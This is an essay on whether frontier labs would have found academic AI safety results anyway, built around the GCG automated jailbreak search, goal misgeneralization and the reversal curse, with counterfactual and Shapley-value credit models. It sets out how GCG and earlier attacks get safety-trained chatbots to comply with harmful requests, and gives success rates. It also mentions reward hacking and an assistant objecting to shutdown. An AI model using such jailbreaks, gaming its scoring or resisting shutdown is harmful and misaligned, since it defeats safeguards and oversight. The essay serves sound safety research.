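# Would frontier AI labs have reached academic safety results anyway?

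## What does it mean to say labs would have reached a result anyway?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Some of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest happens in universities, nonprofits and volunteer projects, and the labs now use several ideas that began there to test and study their own models. The credit outside researchers deserve depends partly on what the labs would have found without them, and how soon.

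One example is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its makers trained it to refuse. For a while people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. Then *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searches for them, and showed that its output worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. None of the four authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. When OpenAI (2024) announced that one of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, was joining its board, it listed his team's 2023 work on automated safety testing among his achievements. By 2025 Google was routinely running automated attacks on its own models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on one family of them, describes a game between populations of attacker programs and the model under test.

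The labs may have been only months away from finding the university group's result themselves. They had the models, the computing power and good reason to look. Zou and colleagues call their search "a simple extension" of AutoPrompt, a method that other researchers had published in 2020. Google may have taken only the general idea from the university group, or nothing. Its attackers write ordinary language and never see inside the model, whereas the search by Zou and colleagues needs the model's internals. One of the papers Google cites for its practice also dates from 2022, before Zou and colleagues published their search. However, AutoPrompt had by then been public for three years, and the earlier automatic searches that Zou and colleagues knew of had not reliably broken safety-trained chatbots.

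Funders and researchers deciding what to work on care about who is right. A funder who pays for a result that a lab would have produced three months later has only made it arrive three months sooner, which may or may not be worth the money. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, a publication it also funds. Researchers choosing a project face a similar question, even if they work at a lab. In *Bronson Schoen's Shortform*, Schoen advises safety-minded lab staff to prefer work that the teams making models more capable will not do anyway. Schoen's example of work to leave to those teams is reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it. Schoen says labs will do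 much of the work on reward hacking regardless, because it is becoming a commercial problem.

### Three results

Zou and colleagues posted their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in July 2023. They were at Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit) and the Bosch Center for AI, which is an industrial company's research arm and not a frontier lab.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They were affiliated with the universities of Cambridge, Tübingen and Edinburgh, and with DeepMind.

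Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given model behaviour. In August 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The paper came out under Anthropic's name, but its three core authors also listed affiliations with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto research institute.

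### Four different claims

Saying that a lab would have reached a result anyway could mean that it would have noticed the phenomenon, built the method, seen why the result mattered, or told anyone about it. The answer can be yes for some of these and no for others, even for a single discovery, as it was for a small one in 2023.

In September 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. None of them listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. They invented 30 facts about fictitious celebrities, wrote each one in 30 different ways, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on these sentences. When the training sentences put the description before the name ("The composer of this piece is so-and-so"), the model gave the correct name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description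 for a name only 0.1% of the time. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child in only 33%.

One lab had already noticed this phenomenon a month earlier. Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. They found that a training text's influence on an output fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues cite this as further evidence for their result, from a completely different approach. They also mention Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and published the same finding a few days after Berglund and colleagues did.

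Anthropic's researchers used a far more demanding method, which needs access to a model's parameters and training data, and did not report the simple test with invented celebrities. Their method showed that the failure affects a model's original training on vast amounts of text, which the simple test could not show. Berglund and colleagues tested only later, smaller-scale training, and say this was because of cost. Anthropic could have run the celebrity test in about an afternoon, but whether anyone there would have done so depends on how important they thought the finding was.

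The record is mixed on whether Grosse and colleagues recognized the effect's importance. They called it surprising in their abstract, but gave it only one subsection among several on how large models generalize. Berglund and colleagues devoted a whole paper to it, gave it a memorable name, the reversal curse, and argued that it exposes a basic failure to generalize beyond the training text. Recognizing importance may also have mattered for GCG. Zou and colleagues ask in their paper why nobody had built such an attack before, given how little they had added to existing methods. They guess that earlier researchers wanted to fool text classifiers, a task for which a string of gibberish proves nothing, and so did not pursue what gibberish might do to a chatbot. If they are right, earlier researchers lacked a reason to want the method.

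A lab could also reach a result without publishing it. Anthropic did publish its finding about word order, but labs will not always publish. Transformer reports that from around 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications, and said that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one person's anonymous account of one company, and labs have published awkward material, such as Anthropic's paper on influence functions, which features an AI assistant that objects to being shut down. Still, a communications department would be especially reluctant to approve a paper showing how to break ChatGPT, Bard and Claude by name. A lab might well have discovered GCG and used it privately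 for years. That would have helped the lab's own safety nearly as much as publishing it, but would have been almost useless to everyone else, including the other labs.

### Who counts as outside

For the question to make sense, "academic work" has to mean any research led from universities, nonprofits or volunteer programmes outside the frontier labs. Even with that broad definition, hardly anything in the three cases is wholly academic or wholly lab work.

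Goal misgeneralization looks like the most independent of the three, but labs contributed to it in several ways. The AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme, brought the authors together, and one of the lead authors, Jack Koch, listed no institution. DeepMind is on the paper because Laurent Orseau joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors and ran one of the experiments. The phrase "goal misgeneralization" came from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher; Langosco and colleagues had been calling it "objective robustness failure". They trained their agents in modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games that OpenAI had built and released for research. Without the labs' contributions, the work would have been slower and had a worse name, but it counts as academic because outsiders led it.

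The paper on influence functions is the reverse, lab work that rests on academic precursors, meaning earlier ideas, tools or experiments on which someone later builds a result. Influence functions come from statistics, where Hampel described them in 1974. Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017, and in 2018 George and colleagues published the approximation that reduced the computation enough for large models. Grosse and colleagues were at Anthropic when they found their result, so the sensible question is whether the company would have found it without those earlier methods, or without three people from Toronto, rather than whether it would have found what academics found first.

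Zou and colleagues were all outsiders, but they developed the GCG attack on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. They suspect that this is partly why the attack carried over so well to OpenAI's models.

Researchers are no easier to sort into academia and labs than papers are. Kolter is still a professor, but Fortune (2025) describes him as the head of a four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases if it finds them unsafe. He also holds a post at Bosch and advises Gray Swan, a security startup he co-founded. When Anthropic reported on the safety of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the results it highlighted included a score on a Gray Swan benchmark. Paul Christiano has changed employers, so whether one of his ideas counts as a lab idea depends on when he had it. He left OpenAI, founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and later worked for the US government's Center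 for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and the safety committee that Kolter chairs.

Any count of academic and corporate research depends on some arbitrary decisions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds 3,578 academic papers on generative AI and 1,527 corporate ones, but adds in a footnote that experts constantly move between the two sectors. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from the effective altruism community (which funds much of the field), instead groups the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI with independent researchers and specialist institutes. It estimates that perhaps a third of this group's work happens at universities, but leaves that third out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. By that method, the goal misgeneralization paper would probably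 not count as academic, because its money came from the AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody can observe a world in which the academic work never happened, so people rely on six kinds of indirect evidence. Each requires some assumption about what a lab would have done next.

- Work already underway at a lab when the outsiders published. A dated draft or a half-finished experiment would be the best thing a sceptic could produce. Outsiders rarely get to see one, and projects that are underway often fail.

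- Near misses, in which a group had what it needed to find a result and did not find it. OpenAI had one with goal misgeneralization. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, took apart an agent that had learned to play CoinRun, a game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues later trained agents the same way, moved the coin, and watched them run to the end of the level regardless. A near miss counts against the claim that a lab was months away, though less so if, as here, the researchers were looking for something else.

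- Multiple discovery, where two or more groups reach the same result independently, as with the Reversal Curse. It suggests that the result was there for the taking. But it matters who the groups were. Koch and Langosco each proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization independently of the other, and by then at least one suitable test had been on a public forum since 2019. That makes it likely that some outsider would have done the experiment. It says much less about the labs.

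- Dates, which establish who was first in public but not who knew first. They also show when independence ended. Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so whatever those four companies did about automated jailbreaks afterwards cannot show what they would have done uninformed.

- Citations. A lab may cite a paper it did not need, or use one and never cite it.

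- Statements by the people involved, who know the most and have the most at stake. An announcement of a new board member is a poor place to look for doubts about his research. The note in which Langosco and colleagues record who proposed and ran each experiment deserves more trust, since co-authors had to agree on it, but it covers only the people on the paper and not what anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind was planning at the time.

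## How can credit be measured when someone else would have made the discovery later?

Suppose a lab had a dated draft proving that it would have reached a result six months after a university group published it. That would establish what would have happened without the group, but not how much credit the group deserves, because there are several ways to measure credit, and they disagree most when someone else would have made the discovery soon after.

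The simplest measure is the but-for test, which credits a group with a result only if it would not have come about without the group's work. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay on measuring charitable impact, calculates this credit as the value of the world with the contributor minus its value without them. This works well when nobody else would have done the work, but when somebody would have, it can give everyone zero credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each gets zero credit. Sempere counts this as a failure of the test, since calculus was valuable and somebody invented it.

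### The second rock

Philosophers study the same problem as preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. In *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis (2000) gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's equally well-aimed rock flies through the space where it stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet she clearly broke it. Philosophers call this late preemption because the backup cause is still on its way when the effect happens.

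In early preemption, the backup cause stops before it can produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. In late preemption, the backup is still under way when the first cause succeeds. Research has both kinds. Allen-Zhu and Li's paper on the Reversal Curse appeared days after the first one, which is late preemption that everyone could see. A lab that reads a preprint and quietly drops its own half-finished project is a case of early preemption, and outsiders may never learn that the project existed.

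One reply is that Billy would have caused a different shattering, because it would have come slightly later. This reply is sometimes good enough. Lewis notes that the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later anyway, but that this is no reason to deny that hanging killed him. The reply is less convincing for the bottle, because people ordinarily say that an event could have happened a little later and still have been the same event. Lewis thinks there is no determinate answer to how much later it could have happened before becoming a different event, because people have never made up their minds about it.

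Whether a research result passes the but-for test therefore depends on which event one asks about. If Zou and colleagues had not published their automated jailbreak search, a lab might have published one in July 2024, a date invented for the example. In that case, the academics get all the credit for the method being known by July 2023, but none for it being known by 2026. A defender of the academics and a sceptic can reach opposite verdicts, both correct, by choosing different dates.

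The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a repair, which Lewis takes up, that one event causes another if, without it, the other would not have happened at all or would have happened later. By this test Suzy is a cause of the shattering, because she hastened it and Billy did not. Lewis wanted to count events that delay an effect as well, but saw that any test of this kind counts too many things as causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time of death and so becomes one of its causes. By the same standard, anyone who fixed a broken server a day early at Carnegie Mellon would be a cause of GCG. Lewis answers that such differences are a matter of degree, and that people may neglect the negligible ones. If so, measuring the delay makes more sense than asking whether there was one.

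### Measuring the head start

Call the day the academics publish day zero, and let T be the time until the lab would have got there by itself, without having read their paper. Nobody knows T, so treat it as random. Then choose a horizon H, the furthest ahead one cares to look. The academics' head start is T if the lab would have arrived before the horizon, and H if it would not. Its average is the expected acceleration:

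expected acceleration = ∫₀ᴴ P(T > t) dt

Here P(T > t) is the probability that the lab would still be without the result at time t. The academics make a difference at a given moment only if the lab would still lack the result then, so the integral adds up that probability over every moment until the horizon. Medical statisticians use the same quantity to describe how long patients in a trial live within a fixed period. *Restricted mean survival time*, a paper on the design of such trials, defines it as the area under the survival curve, which here is P(T > t) plotted against t.

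The formula needs an assumption about how likely the lab is to arrive at each moment. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the general rule that the probability of no arrival falls exponentially with the accumulated arrival rate. If the rate is a constant r per year, then P(T > t) = exp(−rt), and the integral is (1 − exp(−rH))/r. The table uses a five-year horizon and three invented arrival rates.

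| Lab's arrival rate per year (invented) | Average wait for the lab, with no horizon | Chance the lab still lacks the result after 5 years | Expected acceleration within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 61% | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 8% | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 6 months | under 0.01% | 0.5 years |

The choice of horizon matters a lot for a slow lab but hardly at all for a fast one. Extending the horizon to ten years raises the top figure from 3.9 to 6.3 years and leaves the bottom figure at half a year. So people who agree that a lab was close behind don't need to agree on a horizon.

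Uncertainty about the lab's rate tends to increase the credit due to the academics. If someone thinks the rate was equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, the expected acceleration is the average of 3.9 and 0.5 years, or about 2.2 years. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula gives only 0.9 years, which is too low because it ignores the real possibility that the lab would have taken a decade. A confident claim that the lab would have had the result within months therefore needs good evidence, since even a modest chance that the lab would have been very slow adds a lot to the expected acceleration.

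If a second university group was also likely to find the result, T should run until anyone else would first have found it, which reduces the expected acceleration. For independent groups with constant rates, the rates add. If a lab and a rival university each have an invented rate of 0.5, their combined rate is 1, and the expected acceleration falls from 1.8 years to about 1. That figure measures the credit of the one group that published. To measure the credit of academic work as a whole, the rival university should be grouped with the publishing group, so only the lab's rate counts and the expected acceleration is again 1.8 years.

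A constant rate also describes companies poorly. A lab may ignore a problem until it starts to cost money and then solve it quickly. If it did nothing for two years and then worked at a rate of 2 per year, the expected acceleration over five years would be about 2.5 years. An estimate based only on the later rate would be six months.

Finally, we have to decide what counts as a lab reaching the same result. Lewis's final theory considers how an event happens as well as when, and a lab that found GCG and kept it private would have brought about a rather different event. To measure the benefit to everyone else, we have to extend T until the lab would have published, and it may never have done so.

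### What the time is worth

If the result is worth the same amount each year, the head start is worth that amount times the expected acceleration. For example, if the result were worth 10 units a year and the arrival rate were 0.5, the academics would have added about 18 units. If the result's value changes over time, the head start is worth ∫₀ᴴ v(t) P(T > t) dt, where v(t) is the yearly value of having the result at time t.

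The weighting matters most for early warnings, which can lose their value quickly. A warning about a chatbot's weakness is useful while the company still runs that chatbot and attackers haven't yet found the weakness. If the warning starts out worth the same 10 units a year but loses half its value about every four months, the 18 units shrink to 4. How slow the lab was then makes little difference. Cutting its arrival rate from 0.5 to 0.1 more than doubles the expected acceleration, but raises the value only from 4 units to about 4.8, because nearly all the extra time comes when the warning has little value left.

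A short head start can also be very valuable if a deadline falls within it. Suppose a company will release a model in three months and will fix a weakness only if it hears about it before then. A lab that would take six months on average to find the weakness has a 61% chance of missing that deadline, so the academics' earlier result keeps 61% of its full value. If the release is two years away, the lab has less than a 2% chance of missing it, and the academics have added almost nothing. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a lead of only six months isn't enough to conclude that a contribution was small.

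### Sharing out the whole

Acceleration is still a but-for measure, since it credits the academics only with what the world would have lacked without them. Their credit is small if a lab was close behind, but the lab does not necessarily earn the rest. If the academics published first, the lab's own but-for credit may be zero.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the whole value among the contributors. If they join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total, and a contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Sempere explains that this is the only rule that meets four simple conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who would add the same to any group get the same share, someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for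 each. The sequel, *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020), gives a shortcut for two contributors. Each gets what they could have achieved alone, plus half the surplus from having both, which can be negative.

In one invented case, academics and a lab are substitutes. The academics alone would produce 10 units of value, the lab alone would produce 8 because it would make the discovery later, and the two together would produce 10. The academics add 10 if they join first and 2 if they join after the lab, so their average contribution is 6. The lab adds 8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its average is 4.

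In the other case, the academics and the lab are complements. The academics have an idea worth 2 units by itself, the lab has computing power worth nothing without an idea, and together they produce 10 units. The academics add 2 if they join first and 10 if they join second, which again averages 6. The lab adds nothing if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, which again averages 4.

| Invented case | Academics alone | Lab alone | Both | But-for credit (academics, lab) | Shapley credit (academics, lab) |
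|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Complements | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10, 8 | 6, 4 |

Deciding what to fund and sharing out praise need different measures. Suppose the academic work costs 5 units and the lab will do its part regardless. With complements, the academic work adds much more than it costs. With substitutes, it costs more than twice what it adds. A funder who looked only at Shapley credit, which is 6 in both cases, would fund the work both times. A prize committee that relied on but-for credit would have only 2 units to hand out for substitutes, leaving 8 credited to nobody, and 18 for complements, which is more than there is to share.

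Even for assigning praise, Shapley values depend on who counts as a single contributor. If a university group and a lab were both indispensable, each gets half the credit. If the group's four authors are counted separately, and each was indispensable, all five contributors get a fifth and the university's share rises to four-fifths. Sempere lists several reasonable-sounding conditions that the Shapley value fails to meet. One is that credit should not depend on how contributors are grouped. Another is that credit should track effort, yet someone who only makes the phone call that starts a project gets as much as someone who pays half its cost and does half the work.

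Shapley values also give more credit to a contributor who supplies something nobody else can. Sempere considers an organisation with one post to fill and three equally good applicants who are otherwise idle. If filling the post creates 100 units of value, the organisation is credited with 75 and each applicant with about 8. Earlier work can be in the same position as the organisation. If AutoPrompt was indispensable to GCG, and any of three groups could have built GCG from it, AutoPrompt's creators would get three-quarters of the credit, though neither condition is established here.

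### Counting the backups

All of these measures need numbers that nobody has. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, offers a cruder one that mostly requires counting. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Suzy's responsibility for breaking the bottle is 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on her if Billy had not thrown. Billy's is zero, because his rock never hit anything.

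On this measure, academics who published first get 1/2 if one lab would have made the discovery later and 1/4 if three labs would have, while the labs get 0. The fractions are not shares of a whole and need not sum to 1. In the bottle example, Suzy gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0. The measure's main weakness here is that it ignores time. A lab that was a week behind reduces the academics' responsibility as much as one that was two years behind, provided both would have made the discovery before the date in question.

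Chockler and Halpern have a second measure, the degree of blame, for people who did not know the facts when they acted. It is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew. In their example, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same calculation applies to credit. Researchers who thought there was a 60% chance that one lab was behind them (another invented figure) could have expected a responsibility of 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7. Judging their choice of project by this figure seems fairer than judging it by facts about a lab's plans that came out years later. The figure still leaves out what else they could have done with their time, which Chockler and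 Halpern say they deliberately exclude from their definitions.

### The argument over Shapley values

Sempere originally argued, in the 2019 essay, that people should use the Shapley value to choose their projects as well as to divide praise fairly. The main example comes from Rohin Shah, who later gave goal misgeneralization its name. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs all $2,000 and yields 15 units, or they can each fund a separate project that yields 10. The joint project would fail without either of them, so the but-for test gives each of them credit for all 15 units. If they choose by that test, they both prefer the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Shapley credit for the joint project is only 7.5 each, so people who maximize Shapley credit will choose the separate projects.

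The same essay applies the reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available, and the first release does all the damage. Under the but-for test, none of them is responsible for the harm, whereas the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of it. Anyone who publishes an attack on the grounds that somebody else would have published it anyway is relying on the but-for test, and should accept that it also reduces their credit for the discovery.

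The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a small change to Shah's example, and Sempere quotes the reply in the 2020 sequel. Suppose Alice has already paid her $1,000 into the joint project. Bob can now complete it, producing 15 units of value, or fund something else that produces 10. A simple Shapley calculation still credits him with only 7.5 for the joint project, so if he follows it he will choose the alternative, even though completing the project would do more good. Ord suggested treating decisions that other people have already made as fixed, and using Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still open.

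Sempere objected that this invites manipulation, since people could commit early to a favourite cause to attract everyone else's money. A lab could do the reverse by announcing that it would never work on some problem. Outside work on that problem would then look more valuable, and the lab might get the result for free. In the sequel, Sempere is much less enthusiastic about Shapley values than in the original. He distinguishes coordinating with people from rewarding, punishing and motivating them, and from dividing the gains afterwards, and warns against using Shapley values indiscriminately for all of these.

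David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* reopened the argument using Covid vaccines as an example. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of producing a vaccine. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. If each team is credited with 12.5% of the value of a vaccine, their combined credit is 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim worried that funders who reasoned this way would turn down all three teams even when a vaccine was well worth having.

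Commenters answered that 12.5% is the correct figure for a team that knows the other two are going ahead, and one of them constructed a case in which Shapley values do worse. Suppose success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One team yields an expected 2 units after costs, two teams also yield 2, and three yield only 1. The third team adds 1 unit of expected value at a cost of 2, so it should not join. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, calculated that its Shapley value is a third of a unit, so a team that joins whenever its Shapley value is positive will join. Grilo pointed out that the team should compare that third of a unit with other uses of its money, which might well keep it out. But this comparison helps only if the team has a better use for the money, and the third attempt is wasteful even if it doesn't.

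The critics have the stronger argument when the question is what to do next. Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were "the wrong tool", but criticized the advice to estimate counterfactuals better for avoiding the problem of how to cooperate when everyone's best choice depends on everyone else's.

That problem can arise between academics and labs. In the invented example of substitutes, the academics alone would produce 10 units and the lab alone 8. Suppose the academics would have to give up 3 units to do the work, and the lab 1. If the lab expects the academics to publish, its own work would add nothing, so it does something else. If the academics expect the lab to do the work, they would give up 3 units to add 2, so they do something else too. Both reasoned correctly from what they believed about the other, but nobody makes the discovery. One commenter suggested that the vaccine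 teams simply talk to each other, which is harder when one side is a company that keeps its research plans secret.

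## Would labs have found automated jailbreak search without academic work?

Companies usually keep their research plans secret, but in June 2023 a team led from Google DeepMind published something close to a plan for automating jailbreak search. Seven of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one of the seven was also affiliated with the University of Washington. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) reported that existing programs for attacking language models with text were too weak to break safety-trained chatbots reliably. They conjectured that better programs would succeed, and called on other researchers to work on the problem. About a month later, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with a program called GCG.

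GCG is software that searches for text that a user can add to a request to make a safety-trained model comply instead of refusing. Zou and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that their techniques "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" that wanted harmful output from a model. They were defending their decision to publish, so they had a reason to make the discovery sound easy. But if they were right, how much later the labs would have found these techniques without them depends mostly on whether a lab had such a team and what tools it would have used.

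### The near miss at Google DeepMind

Carlini and colleagues tried two existing attack programs, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chatbot released at the end of March 2023. ARCA got Vicuna to produce a chosen toxic phrase in 6% to 8% of attempts, and GBDA in at most 1%. Either Vicuna's safety training worked or the attacks were weak. To find out which, the team tested the programs on an older model, GPT-2, using puzzles they had already solved by brute force. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as much text to work with, ARCA failed on more than two-thirds of them.

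The text attacks were poor, and the team also had a reason to expect better ones to work. Its doctored pictures succeeded every time against several open chatbots that accept both pictures and text. Pictures are easier to attack because a program can alter them by tiny amounts, whereas it has to change text a whole chunk at a time. If that difficulty was all that protected the chatbots from text attacks, someone would probably find a way around it.

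Few teams were better placed to find the attack in June 2023. These researchers believed it existed, and they had a way to tell good attack programs from bad ones. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had been breaking the defences of image classifiers since at least 2017. But they did not test AutoPrompt, the 2020 program that GCG extends. They left out several older attacks because they thought ARCA generalized and outperformed them. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, AutoPrompt broke Vicuna on 95% of single harmful requests.

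The Google DeepMind team would have had to change its task, as well as add AutoPrompt to its list, to get that figure. Carlini and colleagues tried to make particular toxic words appear in the reply to a harmless conversation, whereas the 95% is for getting the model to go along with a harmful request in any wording. When Zou and colleagues demanded an exact harmful wording, AutoPrompt's success rate on Vicuna fell to 25%.

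This was an unusual near miss because the team knew it had missed something. Seven people at the lab were looking for it, and they had announced what they expected to find. But they also invited everyone else to look, which suggests that they had no working attack, since researchers a few weeks from a solution would have had some reason to keep quiet until they finished.

### Who wrote the GCG paper

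Two members of that team, Carlini and Milad Nasr, are now listed as authors on the GCG paper, but this doesn't settle the matter in the lab's favour, because the version released in July 2023 appears to have had only four authors, none of them at a frontier lab. Metz (2023), who covered the paper for the New York Times on the day of its release, names Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. A later version lists six, with Carlini and Nasr at Google DeepMind. Metz also reports that the researchers disclosed their methods to Google earlier that week, which would have been odd if two Google DeepMind employees had been working on the paper all along.

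Carlini and Nasr may have joined to help with a revision, or the four may have wanted to acknowledge earlier help, so their names on the later version are poor evidence that Google DeepMind took part in the original discovery. The June paper is better evidence of a lab contribution, because Zou and colleagues credit it and another 2023 paper with part of the idea of what the search should aim for. Without the lab's researchers, GCG might have taken a little longer too.

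### What the labs' own red teams had automated

Before July 2023, three labs had published accounts of red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its failures. Each had automated some of this work.

DeepMind had gone furthest. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to judge the replies. All the authors were at DeepMind, though Ethan Perez also listed New York University. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The team then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and it succeeded more than 40% of the time. But its questions became repetitive, and 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

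People still decided which failures to look for and wrote the instructions for the question-writing model. The classifier was trained on conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. The chatbot being tested relied on a hand-written prompt to shape its behaviour, so the program only had to find questions that led to bad answers, without overcoming the kind of safety training that makes later chatbots refuse.

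At Anthropic, people wrote the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores replies for harm. Anthropic had therefore automated only part of the judging. Its researchers planned to compare their hand-written attacks with the kind that DeepMind had generated.

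OpenAI also relied on people to find jailbreaks. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes work by more than 50 outside experts, whom the company began recruiting in August 2022. Paid labelers also tried to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI used software to write some of the training prompts, sort prompts into categories and grade the model's answers, but the document describes no program that searches for new jailbreaks, and the ones it prints are hand-written. OpenAI acknowledged that training on the labelers' attempts had not fully solved the problem.

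The labs' next big step was to bring in more people. In May 2023, eleven weeks before GCG was published, *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies had agreed to let hackers test their models.

Both red teams knew about automated attacks that use nonsensical text. Perez and colleagues cited two papers that had used programs to find such text, but set the approach aside because they wanted questions that real users might ask. Ganguli and colleagues noted that the results of these attacks often look arbitrary and unintelligible to people, and called them a different kind of attack from the ones they were considering. Both decisions made sense in 2022, when the main worry was a chatbot insulting an ordinary customer. But they make it hard to argue that the red teams were on their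 way to GCG, because more of the same work would have produced better attacks in readable language.

That is roughly what happened later. The attackers in Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 write in ordinary language, as DeepMind's did in 2022. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming through self-play, cites both the DeepMind work and GCG.

### What the universities had built

The programs that did search for nonsense came largely from universities and were mostly built for purposes other than jailbreaking. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Oregon and Nanjing University, presented a program that fools text classifiers by changing a few characters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a P moved a news story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from the World category to Science and Technology. The aim was to expose such weaknesses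 and train classifiers to resist them. These attacks could only make a classifier mislabel text, so nobody had much reason to be frightened.

In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues tried to find out what language models know. Four of the five authors were at the University of California, Irvine, and the fifth had a Berkeley address. Their program found strings of words that look like nonsense to people but draw out a model's knowledge. With such a string added to its input, a model with no special training could tell whether a film review was positive or negative with 91% accuracy. They worked with models that fill in blanks, but noted that the method would be trivial to extend to models that continue a text, as chatbots do. They also made their code public.

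ARCA, the stronger of the two programs that the Google DeepMind team tested, was closest to GCG in purpose. Jones, Dragan and colleagues built it at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon to help developers find failures before releasing a model, and described it in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). For example, it can search for an inoffensive input that leads a model to produce something abusive. It came out in March 2023, four months before GCG.

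All three papers list only university affiliations, so the academic credit is about as clear as it gets in this field. The academic work also matters for the June paper, because the Google DeepMind team measured the weakness of text attacks by testing ARCA. Without the academic programs, the team would have had only its results on images and a hunch about text.

### How much GCG improved on AutoPrompt

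Zou and colleagues call the difference between GCG and AutoPrompt a "seemingly minor change". They tested both programs on Vicuna and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta that is more resistant to these attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Vicuna-7B: AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat: AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
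| Make the model produce an exact harmful wording | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Make it comply with a single harmful request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Find one text that works for 25 requests | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| Use that same text on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

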